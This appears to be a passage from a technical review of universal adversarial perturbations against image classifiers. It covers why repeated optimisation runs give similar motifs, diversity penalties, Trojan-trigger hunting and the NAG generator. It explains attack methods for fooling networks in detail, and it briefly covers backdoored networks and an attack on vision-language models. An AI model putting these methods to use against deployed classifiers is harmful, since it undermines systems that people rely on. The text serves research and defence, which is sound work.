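A weaker version of the same idea is that the useful directions for different images lie in a small subspace, so every run ends up somewhere inside it. To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for each image $x$ the smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes its label, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary. They scaled these normal vectors to length one, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. Each squared singular value measures how much of the columns' total squared length lies along one direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, all normals are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero.

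On CaffeNet the singular values fell off much faster than those of random unit vectors, so the normals at different images overlap a great deal. Adding a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled the network on nearly 38 per cent of images that had not been used to compute the subspace, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector from the whole space.

So the subspace helps explain the similarity, but it doesn't determine the pattern. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, which is also the maximum reported for the GoogLeNet perturbations. The optimised perturbation also did much better than the random one, at 85 per cent, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to their algorithm choosing a specific direction within the subspace. The more the direction matters, the less a good perturbation can vary. But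 they did not check whether repeated runs choose the same direction.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute a direction of this kind outright. For a small perturbation, the change in a hidden layer's output is approximately $J(x)\delta$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. Their method looks for the perturbation that disturbs the layer most over a batch of images,

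$$\max_\delta\ \sum_j\|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p=\varepsilon .$$

With $p=q=2$, the solution is the top singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, and the power method finds it from almost any start. Each round multiplies the current vector by $J^\top J$, which scales the component along the $i$-th singular vector by $\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the corresponding singular value, and then rescales the whole vector. If the largest singular value is 20 per cent above the next, 20 rounds increase the ratio of the top component to the next about 1,500-fold. The start affects only the sign of the result, since $\delta$ and $-\delta$ disturb the layer equally, and the mixture of top singular vectors if several singular values tie for the largest.

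Khrulkov and Oseledets used $p=\infty$ and mostly $q=10$ in their experiments, for which there is no such guarantee, and they report no comparison of different starts. With 64 images, their best perturbation for VGG-19 had a fooling rate of 60 per cent on the 50,000 validation images, and 16 images were enough for 56 per cent. Replacing the batch between rounds hardly affected the fooling rate either. The fooling rate of the best direction for a layer thus seems to depend little on which images are used. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) still uses universal singular vectors.

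These patterns look like edges and textures, not objects. Khrulkov and Oseledets compare them to published visualisations of an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet, and perturbations computed from layers near the input tended to be more effective. This may explain why untargeted perturbations for one network share a texture. It does little to explain cat heads, because the objective doesn't include a class and an early layer has no detector for heads.

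### Curved boundaries and the case for diversity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later concluded that the shared normals were only part of the explanation. Their *Analysis* first assumes that the boundaries are locally flat, that every image lies at distance 1 from its boundary, and that the normals lie in a subspace of dimension $m$. It proves that some vector $v$ with a length of order $\sqrt m$ then changes the label of most images, if either $v$ or $-v$ may be added to each. Random noise would need a length of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, the normals span $L-1$ dimensions, so the bound is small. In deep networks, they span many more dimensions than there are classes, and the bound is too loose to explain perturbations as small as those observed.

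Curvature makes up the difference. Imagine the boundary straight ahead of an image, at distance 1. If it is flat, a purely sideways move never reaches it. If it bends towards the image, so that after a sideways move of length $s$ it lies at distance $1-\kappa s^2/2$, the image crosses it at

$$s=\sqrt{2/\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa=0.02$ this is a move of length 10. The formula contains $s^2$, so a move in the opposite direction works equally well. The theorem in the *Analysis* generalises this result. If the boundaries near most images curve in this way along most directions of an $m$-dimensional subspace, there are universal perturbations of length roughly $\kappa^{-1}/\sqrt m+\kappa^{-1/2}$, where $\kappa$ is now a lower limit on the curvature. Random vectors from the subspace should then already be universal perturbations.

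To find such a subspace, the researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 training images and LeNet, a small convolutional network. At the boundary point nearest to each image, they computed the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary bends. They then averaged these matrices and took the subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average. On 1,000 validation images, the boundaries did curve towards the images along random directions in this subspace, provided that $m$ was small enough. The random vectors described earlier came from this subspace. Their fooling rate of nearly 85 per cent is comparable to that of the 2017 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images, and higher than that of vectors drawn from the subspace of normals.

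The *Analysis* reaches the opposite conclusion to Park and colleagues. It argues that the subspace "further explains the high diversity of universal perturbations", because almost any direction in it will work. In its view, this is also why retraining a network on a few universal perturbations helps so little, since an attacker can still use the other directions.

The evidence for curvature is good where the researchers tested it. Perturbations from the 2017 algorithm lay along strongly curved directions for both LeNet and CaffeNet, although nothing in that algorithm refers to curvature. But the 85 per cent figure comes from one small network and very small images. For ImageNet networks, the *Analysis* shows cross-sections of the boundaries but reports no fooling rates for random vectors.

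### Any wrong label, or one chosen label

The two views may be compatible because they concern different goals. A direction that makes a classifier give photographs of trucks nine different wrong labels works for an untargeted attack, but is of little use for a targeted attack meant to produce the label "feline".

An idealised linear classifier shows how much fixing the target class can reduce diversity. It has ten classes whose weight vectors $w_k$ have length one and point as far from each other as possible, so each pair has a cosine of $-1/9$. The boundary between classes $t$ and $k$ has the normal $w_t-w_k$, and all these normals span nine dimensions. For a fixed target class $t$, the only solution is $w_t$, the best direction common to all images, which has a cosine of 0.745 with each of the nine relevant normals. An attacker without a target can choose any of the ten weight vectors,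 which have pairwise cosines of $-0.11$ and would easily count as diverse under the 2017 criterion.

There is some evidence that curved directions in real networks also belong to particular classes. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) tracks the scores of individual classes as images move along the most strongly curved directions, and pairs these directions with target classes that the images enter or leave. Zhang and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that universal perturbations behave like features of a certain class. If curved directions do belong to particular classes, a random mixture of them could fool the network in many ways, while a perturbation for one class would have to concentrate on the few directions that belong to it. This remains a conjecture, because the *Analysis* does not report which labels its random vectors produced.

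When the algorithms stop may matter just as much. The 2017 algorithm stops as soon as the fooling rate exceeds a chosen level, and its developers say they wanted a sufficiently small perturbation, not the smallest one. Projected gradient descent keeps lowering the loss for as long as it runs. Suppose each run reaches the chosen level once a shared component is a third as long as the whole perturbation, and the rest is unrelated to the other runs. The shared component then makes up a ninth of the squared length, so the cosine between two runs is 0.11. Runs that stop early could therefore look almost orthogonal even if they all succeeded because of the same component.

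However, the label that an untargeted perturbation produces may vary less in practice than in the idealised classifier. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, computed an untargeted perturbation for VGG16 with a fooling rate of 97.4 per cent, and the network classified 90.1 per cent of all images as "brain coral". They then optimised untargeted perturbations on images from one class only. Different runs mostly led to the same dominant label, and a different class of training images led to a new one. If untargeted runs already tend to share a label, fixing the target class would remove less variety than the ten weight vectors suggest.

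The same paper compares which images kept their label in five untargeted runs on VGG16. Of 50,000 images, 1,282 kept their label under the third perturbation, 1,307 under the fourth, and 1,028 under both. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be about 34. The perturbations may work in the same way, but much of the overlap probably arises because some images keep their label under almost any perturbation. The overlap was also high between perturbations for different networks, and the images that kept their label tended to contain many edges and repetitive patterns.

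Random sampling from the curved subspace shows that LeNet has a great many universal perturbations. Repeated optimisation shows only where gradient descent tends to end up, which may be a small part of that subspace. The possible perturbations could therefore be diverse even if the computed ones look alike, though no one has measured the diversity of both on the same network.

### More from the network than from the images

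Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that the images in the base set hardly shape the pattern. If they did, one would expect different batches to produce different patterns. The researchers feed the network an image alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and record all the logits each time. They then use the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean, to test whether the image's logits or the perturbation's logits better match those of the sum.

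When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" on VGG19 was added to a photograph of a lorikeet, the perturbation's correlation with the sum was 0.95 and the photograph's was 0.06. With an ordinary perturbation made for that photograph alone, the perturbation's correlation was 0.25 and the photograph's was 0.62. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that images behave like noise to it. In a failed attack, where a photograph of a pineapple kept its label, the photograph had the higher correlation, 0.85 against 0.28 for the perturbation.

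This suggests another reason different starting points could lead to similar patterns. If the images act mostly as noise, averaging over a batch cancels them out, and what remains depends on the network and the target class. Both stay the same when only the starting point or the order of the data changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the images directly by optimising perturbations for eight target classes on four different collections of photographs, then testing them all on ImageNet. For VGG16, the average attack success rate was 75.0 per cent with ImageNet photographs, 75.1 and 74.7 per cent with two collections made for object detection (COCO and VOC), and 73.4 per cent with pictures of places. Changing the network had a far larger effect. Perturbations for "sea lion" optimised on VGG19 succeeded on VGG16 in 44.5 per cent of cases, and those optimised on VGG16 succeeded on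 VGG19 in 13.7 per cent. Between any other two of the five networks tested, the rate was at most 1.7 per cent.

The averages hide exceptions such as the target class "fig" on VGG19, where the success rate was 74.4 per cent with ImageNet photographs but only 24.3 per cent with pictures of places. The number of photographs also matters, especially when they do not come from ImageNet. On VGG16, the success rate was 66.0 per cent with ten ImageNet photographs and 0.7 per cent with ten pictures of places, but close to 82 per cent with 1,000 of either. Success rates do not measure whether the patterns looked the same, although Zhang and colleagues print perturbations in which parts of sea lions are visible.

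The *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* optimises a perturbation for "sea lion" on blank white images. The pattern looks similar to those computed from photographs, and when VGG19 receives it alone, "sea lion" has the highest logit. The visible motifs can thus come from the network alone. Yet when the perturbation was added to real images, VGG19 classified only 0.1 per cent of them as "sea lion". Perturbations that look alike can differ greatly in strength, so appearance is an unreliable guide to it.

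White backgrounds may be a special case, because they add no spatial variation to the gradient. Using random noise as the background produced a striped pattern whose highest logit was "zebra". The background images therefore influence the result, and calling them "noise" is only loosely accurate, since actual noise gives a worse perturbation than photographs of unrelated things.

Park and colleagues varied the number of images instead. They computed perturbations for "bird" on base sets of increasing size and found that the pictures became clearer as the set grew. Recognisable shapes were obvious only from about 64 images upwards. A simple model of averaging behaves in the same way. Suppose that the gradient for each image is a shared part $s$ plus a part peculiar to that image, and that the peculiar part is eight times as long and points in unrelated directions for different images. Averaging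 over $K$ images leaves $s$ as it is and shortens the rest by a factor of $\sqrt K$. The cosine between the average and $s$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+64/K}},$$

which is 0.12 for one image, 0.71 for 64 and 0.89 for 256. The factor of eight is arbitrary, chosen so that the two parts balance at 64 images. Two runs on separate base sets would have a cosine of $1/(1+64/K)$ with each other, rising from 0.015 for one image to 0.8 for 256. On this account, the perturbations should become more alike for the same reason that they become more recognisable. Park and colleagues did not measure similarity at different values of $K$, and the model inherits the weaknesses of the linear case.

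They also tried base sets made up of $K$ altered versions of one photograph. The perturbations still had similar visual characteristics and worked on other images, but the characteristics were less distinct and the perturbations less effective than with a varied base set. The motifs can hardly have come from other photographs, since the set contained only versions of one. They seem to appear when the background has no fixed arrangement of pixels for the perturbation to exploit. Altering one photograph partly prevents a fixed arrangement, as does using many photographs, and a blank image has none.

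*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) traces the similarity to the network's last layers. Towards the end of training, the activations that feed the final linear layer tend to become nearly the same for all images of a class, an effect known as neural collapse. With so little difference left between images, a single perturbation can shift the activations of many of them at once. Ye and colleagues therefore optimise perturbations to change these activations, and report fooling rates between 91.5 and 98.5 per cent on six convolutional networks. The activations of the perturbed images gather around a common direction, which they offer as an explanation of dominant labels.

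Neural collapse could explain why all runs for one class reach the same internal representation in the network, but not how many different pixel patterns can produce it. Attacking networks with more and less collapse from several starting points each would show whether collapse is related to the variety of the patterns, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

### Why the motifs can still move

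Translation explains why patterns can share motifs but not pixels, which the explanations so far do not. In the shift test described earlier, universal perturbations tolerated being moved far better than ordinary ones. Park and colleagues ran it on 256 test images, in steps of four pixels, and got similar results without wrapping the pattern around at the edges. They also ran the test on CIFAR-10 for several target classes.

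In an appendix, Park and colleagues sketch why this should happen. Let $T$ be a shift with wrap-around and $T^{-1}$ the shift back.

1. A shifted photograph $T(x)$ is about as plausible a photograph as $x$. A universal perturbation $\delta$ should therefore work on it, so the network assigns $T(x)+\delta$ to the target class.
2. If the network gives an image the same label wherever its content lies, it also assigns the shifted-back image $T^{-1}(T(x)+\delta)$ to the target class.
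3. This image is the same as $x+T^{-1}(\delta)$, the original photograph with a shifted perturbation.
4. Since $x$ was arbitrary, $T^{-1}(\delta)$ is a universal perturbation too.

An ordinary perturbation fails at the first step, because it only has to work on $x$ and not on $T(x)$.

Both assumptions hold only approximately. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle and the sky at the top, and the network's borders and coarse later layers make it somewhat sensitive to position. This fits the measurements, in which shifted perturbations still had a non-trivial success rate, but a lower one than unshifted perturbations. Park and colleagues computed the perturbations on a fixed set of unshifted images, so they did not build the invariance in by hand.

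If the invariance were exact, each perturbation for a 224 by 224 image would be one of 50,176 that have the same content in different positions and the same loss. The starting point or the first few batches would then determine which one the solver found. Different runs would produce the same motifs in different places, and the pixel cosines could be close to zero for the reason shown in the eight-pixel example.

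If the average loss were exactly invariant to shifts of $\delta$, the linear case could not produce the motifs. The gradient $g$ at $\delta=0$ would also be unchanged by every shift, so it would be a uniform tint, with one value for each colour channel. Cat heads would have to come from the nonlinear part of the network's response. A small irregularity in the start or in the batches probably gives a motif a slight advantage in one place, and later steps strengthen it there. In a real network $g$ is not perfectly uniform, which may draw motifs towards certain parts of the image and make the layouts of separate runs more alike than this argument predicts.

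The argument covers only shifts of the whole pattern, not changes within it, such as two cat heads trading places or moving apart. Such rearrangements are plausible because the final pooling step discards position. But each position in the last layers of a ResNet-18 depends on a large part of the image, so neighbouring motifs affect each other, and some arrangements will work better than others.

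Park and colleagues expect universal perturbations to remain effective under any other transformation that leaves the distribution of images unchanged. Mirroring is a candidate, since a mirrored photograph of a cat is as ordinary as the original and standard training includes random horizontal flips. Heads facing left should then work as well as heads facing right, so runs could also differ in which way the heads face. Upside-down photographs are rare, so there is less reason to expect a run to produce upside-down heads.

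## What changes when the layer representations are pushed apart?

If separate runs keep producing the same motifs, one remedy is to compute several perturbations together and penalise similarity between them. Park and colleagues tried this for the target class "feline". The motifs appeared in new places, but the perturbations still looked similar.

### The orthogonality penalty

Park and colleagues added a term to the objective that encourages "orthogonality of perturbed representations" at different layers of the network. They report that the resulting perturbations, again made under the ℓ2 limit, still appear similar, but with the recognisable patterns arranged differently in space. The evidence is this description and a row of pictures for one target class, printed below the perturbations that came from different starting points alone.

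They do not give the penalty's formula, its weight, the layers it acted on, or how many perturbations they optimised together. They also report no similarity scores or attack success rates, so it is unclear whether the penalty made the representations orthogonal or whether the rearrangement made the perturbations less effective.

A plausible version of the penalty is the following reconstruction, which is not a formula from the paper. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, written out as one long vector. For $m$ perturbations with the same target class $t$, the solver minimises

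$$\sum_{a}\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta_a),t)\right]+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{a<b}\mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\big(h_\ell(x+\delta_a),h_\ell(x+\delta_b)\big)^2\right]$$

with each $\|\delta_a\|_2\le\varepsilon$. The first sum is the usual targeted loss. The second adds up squared cosines over all chosen layers and all pairs, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Squaring puts the minimum at a cosine of zero, so that two representations pointing in opposite directions do not score better than orthogonal ones.

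Squaring the cosine also weakens the penalty's effect as the cosine approaches zero. The derivative of $c^2$ is $2c$, so a pair with a cosine of 0.1 is pushed apart only a fifth as strongly as a pair with a cosine of 0.5. Once two representations are nearly orthogonal, for whatever reason, the penalty does little to change them further.

The closest published formula is in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, which trains a generator with a term that rewards distance between the activations of one image under two perturbations. According to the paper, pushing the activations apart must make the perturbations dissimilar because the image is the same in both cases. This is right, but it doesn't specify how the perturbations will differ.

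### How a motif can satisfy the penalty by moving

Before the final pooling, each entry of a layer's activation vector belongs to one channel $c$ at one position $i$. The inner product of two such vectors is therefore a sum over positions,

$$u\cdot v=\sum_i\sum_c u_{ci}\,v_{ci},$$

and an activation in one perturbation counts towards it only if the other perturbation activates the same channel at the same position. This leaves a loophole:

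1. Two perturbations have a cat's head in the same place. They activate the same channels at the same positions, so the inner product is large and the penalty is high.
2. The head in the second perturbation moves to a region that is nearly blank in the first. At each of the two positions, only one perturbation now has strong cat-head activations, and the products there shrink towards zero.
3. The last layer's channels are averaged over all positions before the network computes its logits. Moving the head leaves these averages roughly as they were, so the "feline" logit changes little.
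4. The penalty has fallen and the targeted loss has hardly risen, so gradient descent has found an improvement without a new motif.

Replacing the head with stripes would also lower the cosine, but the targeted loss would go up unless the stripes raised the "feline" logit about as much as the head did, within the same size limit. Moving the head would probably increase the loss less.

This explains the second row of pictures well, but it is an inference. Park and colleagues describe the rearrangement without offering a mechanism.

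The third step also holds only roughly. The shift test showed that moving a finished universal perturbation makes it somewhat less successful. A solver that optimises the perturbations together can instead form a head in a free spot and adapt it to its surroundings, but how much of the lost success this recovers is unknown.

This loophole allows many perturbations with the same content to have dissimilar representations. Suppose that each perturbation produces four identical heads in the seven by seven grid of a ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, each head occupying one position, with no activations elsewhere. The cosine between two perturbations' representations is then the number of positions they share, divided by four. Twelve perturbations could place their heads without any overlap, which would make every pair of representations orthogonal even though all twelve perturbations have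 the same content. Even with random placement, about 70 per cent of pairs would share no position.

Real heads spread over several positions and affect their neighbours, so there is less room for them than in the example. The example still suggests that if the starting points already put the heads in different places, a penalty on the last layer may have had little left to change. The remark that the arrangement changed makes most sense if the layouts in the first row were more alike, but nobody has measured how alike the layouts are in either row.

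Earlier layers have finer grids. In a standard ResNet-18, neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart after the first group of layers and 32 pixels apart after the last. A small shift can therefore lower the cosine in an early layer while barely changing it in the last, whereas a large shift lowers it in every layer.

The ℓ2 limit may also have helped, because it leaves parts of a perturbation almost blank, and a motif can move into them. An ℓ∞ limit may leave fewer such parts. Park and colleagues show the penalised perturbations only for ℓ2.

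### Other possible causes

The weight $\lambda$ may have been too small. Strengthening the usual motifs would then have improved the objective more than separating the representations, and the new layout might be due as much to chance as to the penalty. One would have to test a range of weights, and measure the success rate at each, to tell whether a stronger penalty produces different motifs or just ruins the attack.

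Another candidate is the photograph, which contributes to both representations when the penalty compares perturbed images. Suppose that the image's part of the activations has length $B$, each perturbation's part has length $S$ and is at right angles to the image's part, and the two perturbation parts have a cosine of $q$ with each other. The cosine between the complete representations is then

$$\frac{B^2+qS^2}{B^2+S^2}.$$

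If the perturbation parts are identical ($q=1$), the cosine is 1. The table shows how far the cosine can fall if they become orthogonal ($q=0$).

| Length of the image's part relative to the perturbation's | Cosine at $q=0$ | Squared cosine at $q=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no image) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

If the image's part of the layer representation is five times as long as the perturbation's, completely separating the two perturbations lowers the penalty by only 8 per cent, so a moderate weight on the penalty would have almost no effect.

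Near the input, the image certainly contributes much more to the representation than the perturbation does. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average photograph in the 2017 experiments has an ℓ2 norm of about 196, compared with at most 6 for the "feline" perturbations. The cosine between the raw pixels of two perturbed copies of such a photograph therefore stays above 0.998, whatever the perturbations look like. Edge filters remove uniform brightness, so the perturbation's share is probably larger after the first layers, but a penalty on early layers could still be mostly constant.

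Deeper in the network, the perturbation can outweigh the image. *SAM Meets UAP* reports a cosine of 0.87 between encoder features of inputs that contain the same universal perturbation but different images, compared with 0.40 between those of an image and its perturbed version. The "sea lion" experiments on VGG19 suggested that the perturbation also outweighs the image in the logits. If a ResNet-18 behaves like these networks, image dominance is a good explanation for a weak effect in early layers but a poor one for the last layers.

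There may also be no other effective way to make the network predict "feline" within the size limit. In that case, no penalty could produce new motifs without lowering the success rate.

Cosine similarities between activations could distinguish these causes. If the optimization reduced the penalty by moving the motifs, the similarity between flattened activations should have fallen while the similarity after pooling stayed high. If the penalty was too weak, both would have stayed high.

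The explanation by movement also depends on the penalty having compared activations position by position. That is the most natural reading of "orthogonality of representations", but Park and colleagues refer readers to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) for similar techniques. *Feature Visualization* mentions penalising the cosine similarity of the examples as one option, but uses a term that ignores position. If the "feline" experiment used that term, moving a head would have reduced the penalty by almost nothing, and something else must explain the result.

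### A penalty that ignores position

Feature visualisation means optimising an image, usually from random noise, so that it strongly activates some part of a network. As with universal perturbations, a single result may show only one of several things that would work. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images at once and add a diversity term based on Gram matrices. They compute the Gram matrix $G^a$ of each image $a$ from a layer's activations and then maximise the usual objective together with

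$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G^b)}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G^a)\|\,\|\operatorname{vec}(G^b)\|},$$

where $\operatorname{vec}$ writes a matrix out as one vector. The fraction is a cosine, so the term is highest when the Gram matrices differ most.

The Gram matrix comes from work on textures. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge wanted a summary of an image that did not depend on location, because a texture such as gravel is the same everywhere. A cat's head therefore contributes the same amount to a Gram matrix wherever it lies, as the motif did in the eight-pixel example. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) calls Gram matrices "fully blind to the global arrangement of objects". This is a drawback when reproducing a brick wall, but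 it helps to separate perturbations because two of them can't count as different merely by having the same motif in different places.

On single neurons and channels of GoogLeNet, the term revealed variety that ordinary optimisation had missed. One neuron in a middle layer had looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur. Photographs that strongly activated it broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another neuron responded to several kinds of curve, one in a later layer to several kinds of ball, and another to cats and foxes but also to car bodies.

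Most of the images in the article maximise a whole channel, summed over positions. A shifted ball activates the channel just as well, so shifting it could have lowered a penalty on flattened activations without producing a new motif, as with a class logit. The variety that Olah and colleagues found is therefore some reason to expect a Gram-matrix term to bring out new motifs in universal perturbations too. But their images have no tight size limit and do not have to override a photograph, and a neuron may respond to more kinds of input than an attacker can use within an ℓ2 norm of 6.

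Olah and colleagues warn that pushing the images to be different can introduce unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. They also say that little is known about the benefits of different diversity terms.

Artefacts of this kind can make the Gram matrices of two perturbations less similar without changing the motifs. Suppose that two perturbations contain the same cat heads, and each adds its own faint background texture. If the heads and the two textures all activate different channels at separate positions, each Gram matrix is the sum of a shared head part and a private texture part. When these parts have equal length, the textures lower the cosine between the two Gram matrices from 1 to 0.5. Making the texture's activations about 1.4 times as strong doubles the length of its part, because the Gram matrix contains products of activations, and the cosine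 falls to 0.2.

Adding texture to escape the penalty weakens the heads under an ℓ2 limit, but might hardly weaken them under an ℓ∞ limit. A Gram-matrix penalty may therefore work better under ℓ2, whereas a position-sensitive penalty has fewer blank areas to use under ℓ∞.

### When a position-sensitive penalty produces shifted copies

Direct evidence that images can satisfy a diversity term by shifting comes from Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. They studied units, where a unit is one channel at one position, and searched for $n$ images that all activate a unit strongly while differing as much as possible. Their objective, which they maximise, is

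$$\sum_a y(x_a)+\alpha\sum_a\log P(x_a)+\lambda\min_{a\neq b}\|h(x_a)-h(x_b)\|_2 .$$

Here $y$ is the unit's activation, $P$ is a separate model's estimate of how natural the image looks, and $h$ is the flattened activation vector of the preceding layer. The distance depends on where activations occur in that layer.

They first tried the diversity term on a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain orientation almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. Without the term, four of six random starts led to the same image. When the term was suitably weighted, the six images spread evenly over all positions of the bands, and the average activation stayed above 80 per cent of the maximum.

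In the repeated "feline" runs, four of the six starts agreed because one position of the bands was slightly better than the rest, although every position worked. Similar results from random starts are therefore weak evidence that no other solutions exist.

In VGG-19, the researchers chose the weight separately for each unit. They tried eleven values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and kept the largest that left the average activation above 90 per cent of the maximum. In one layer examined in detail, the smallest distance between any two images at least doubled, and for some units it grew a hundredfold. A network of the same design with random weights allowed much less variety, so the units' tolerance for variety must come largely from training.

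The same penalty produced different kinds of variation depending on what each unit was sensitive to. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, and its diverse images showed the grid shifted and rotated. Another detected a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view and was sensitive to location, so its images kept the shape in place and varied in colour and size instead.

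A class logit computed from averages over all positions resembles the first unit in this respect. Cadena and colleagues prefer single units to whole channels because an image that maximises a whole channel is shift-invariant by construction. They found far less tolerance to shifts in the early layers of ResNet-50 than in VGG-19, but they were testing individual units, and the final averaging in a residual network still discards position.

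The experiments used whole images with a natural-image prior, so they show that the loophole exists without proving that the "feline" perturbations used it.

Cadena and colleagues also say they use the smallest distance instead of the average because an average can be high even when half of the images are copies of one pattern and half are copies of its opposite. The reconstructed penalty has a similar flaw when the useful features span few dimensions. For example, if six vectors in a plane point in directions 30 degrees apart, the squared cosines over the fifteen pairs add up to 6. The sum is also 6 if three of the vectors point one way and the other three point at right angles to them. The penalty is therefore the same for six different perturbations as for two perturbations repeated three times each, while the smallest angle is 30 degrees for the six different perturbations and zero for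 the repeated ones.

*brat* (2025), on the analysis of brain scans, makes the same objection to average cosine dissimilarity and favours a determinantal measure. This measure depends on the volume the vectors span, so it penalises duplicates more reliably. Neither remedy closes the position loophole, because the vectors for shifted copies of one motif can be far apart and span a large volume.

### Searching for several triggers

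Security researchers have also used a diversity term to find hidden triggers in Trojaned networks. A Trojaned network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured polygon, that an attacker planted in the training data. Researchers can check a suspect network by searching for a pattern that changes its predictions. As with universal perturbations, the search may keep finding the same easy pattern, which may not be the planted trigger.

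Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, therefore run the search several times in a row. Each candidate consists of a mask $m$ that selects pixels and a pattern $\theta$ that replaces them. In round $i$, the loss includes

$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\|m\odot\theta-m_j\odot\theta_j\|_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $m_j\odot\theta_j$ is the trigger from round $j$. The loss falls as the new candidate moves away from all earlier ones. A further term favours triggers in one connected piece.

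This distance compares raw pixels, so a moved trigger counts as a new one. If an earlier trigger has length $r$, an exact copy moved to where the two do not overlap is $1.41r$ away from it. An unrelated pattern is equally far away if it has the same length, sits in the original place and is orthogonal to the earlier trigger. This is acceptable for trigger hunting, because the researchers do not know where the planted trigger is and want candidates in different places.

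The test networks came from TrojAI, a US government competition in Trojan detection. The score was the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random Trojaned network above a random clean one. On data from the competition's fourth round, the full method scored 0.92 with three candidates and 0.89 with two. With one candidate and no diversity term, it scored 0.85. When the detector was trained on only 25 networks, the full method scored 0.77, compared with 0.68 without the diversity term.

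Hu and colleagues credit the diversity loss, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats that it contributed. But removing the loss also reduced the number of candidates from three to one, so the drop could come from having fewer attempts. The detector also takes the value of the diversity loss as an input, which further complicates the comparison. The missing control is three searches from different starting points without the diversity loss.

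The search also does not specify which wrong label the model should output. A new candidate can therefore differ by leading to another class, which is one of the researchers' aims. An attacker who wants several perturbations for "feline" cannot use this kind of variety.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have tested a Gram-matrix term on separately optimised universal perturbations for one class, or repeated the orthogonality experiment on them with measurements. Four arXiv searches, two of them limited to 2025 and 2026, found no such test, but they were not exhaustive.

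Recent papers on universal perturbations mostly pursue other goals. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the network's parameters and the data during optimisation to make one perturbation work more widely. *LAMP* (2026), which attacks language models that take images as input, pushes the hidden states of perturbed inputs away from those of clean inputs, so two identical perturbations could both do well on its loss. *Semantic Router* (2025) trains a single perturbation that sends different inputs to different targets, and notes that earlier work on finding several perturbations at once gave each its own target.

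Results with pairwise terms are more encouraging in image generation. *PAPT++* (2026) penalises the average similarity between generated images of one class, using features from the vision network DINOv2. Without the penalty, its generator produced eyeglasses with similar frames, seen from the front against blurred, colourful backgrounds. Adding the penalty varied the viewpoints, frame shapes and lens colours. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusts the starting noise of an image generator. Each of its diversity objectives improved all the diversity measures, but its own the most.

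The choice of measure still affects what varies. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) selects sets of images from candidates generated for the same description. For "a giant neon rose", ordinary sampling gave four red roses in similar poses. Selecting with one diversity measure gave images in different colours, while using a measure based on DINO features gave images with different content. All the candidates for a photograph of Albert Einstein were black and white, so selection could not yield a colour one with any measure.

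A trained generator mostly produces plausible images, so lowering a penalty on similarity requires changing the viewpoint, the object or the scene. A directly optimised perturbation does not have to look plausible, so shifting a motif or adding a faint texture can be enough.

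## Do generators and populations of perturbations produce more variety?

A researcher can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a new perturbation each time, instead of optimising perturbations one by one. Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator called NAG and reported more variety than the 2017 algorithm provides. However, their training objective rewards perturbations that lead to different labels, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a single label. Some generators work with a fixed target class, but there is little data on how much their outputs differ.

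### How NAG works

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random vectors into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Mopuri and colleagues had no collection of perturbations for a generator to imitate, so they replaced the discriminator with the classifier under attack and kept its weights frozen while the generator trained.

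The random vector $z$ has ten values, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A dense layer and five deconvolution layers, which turn smaller grids into larger ones, expand it into an image-sized pattern. A tanh function then maps every value to between −1 and 1. Multiplying by 10 keeps the pattern within the ℓ∞ limit of 10, so no projection step is needed.

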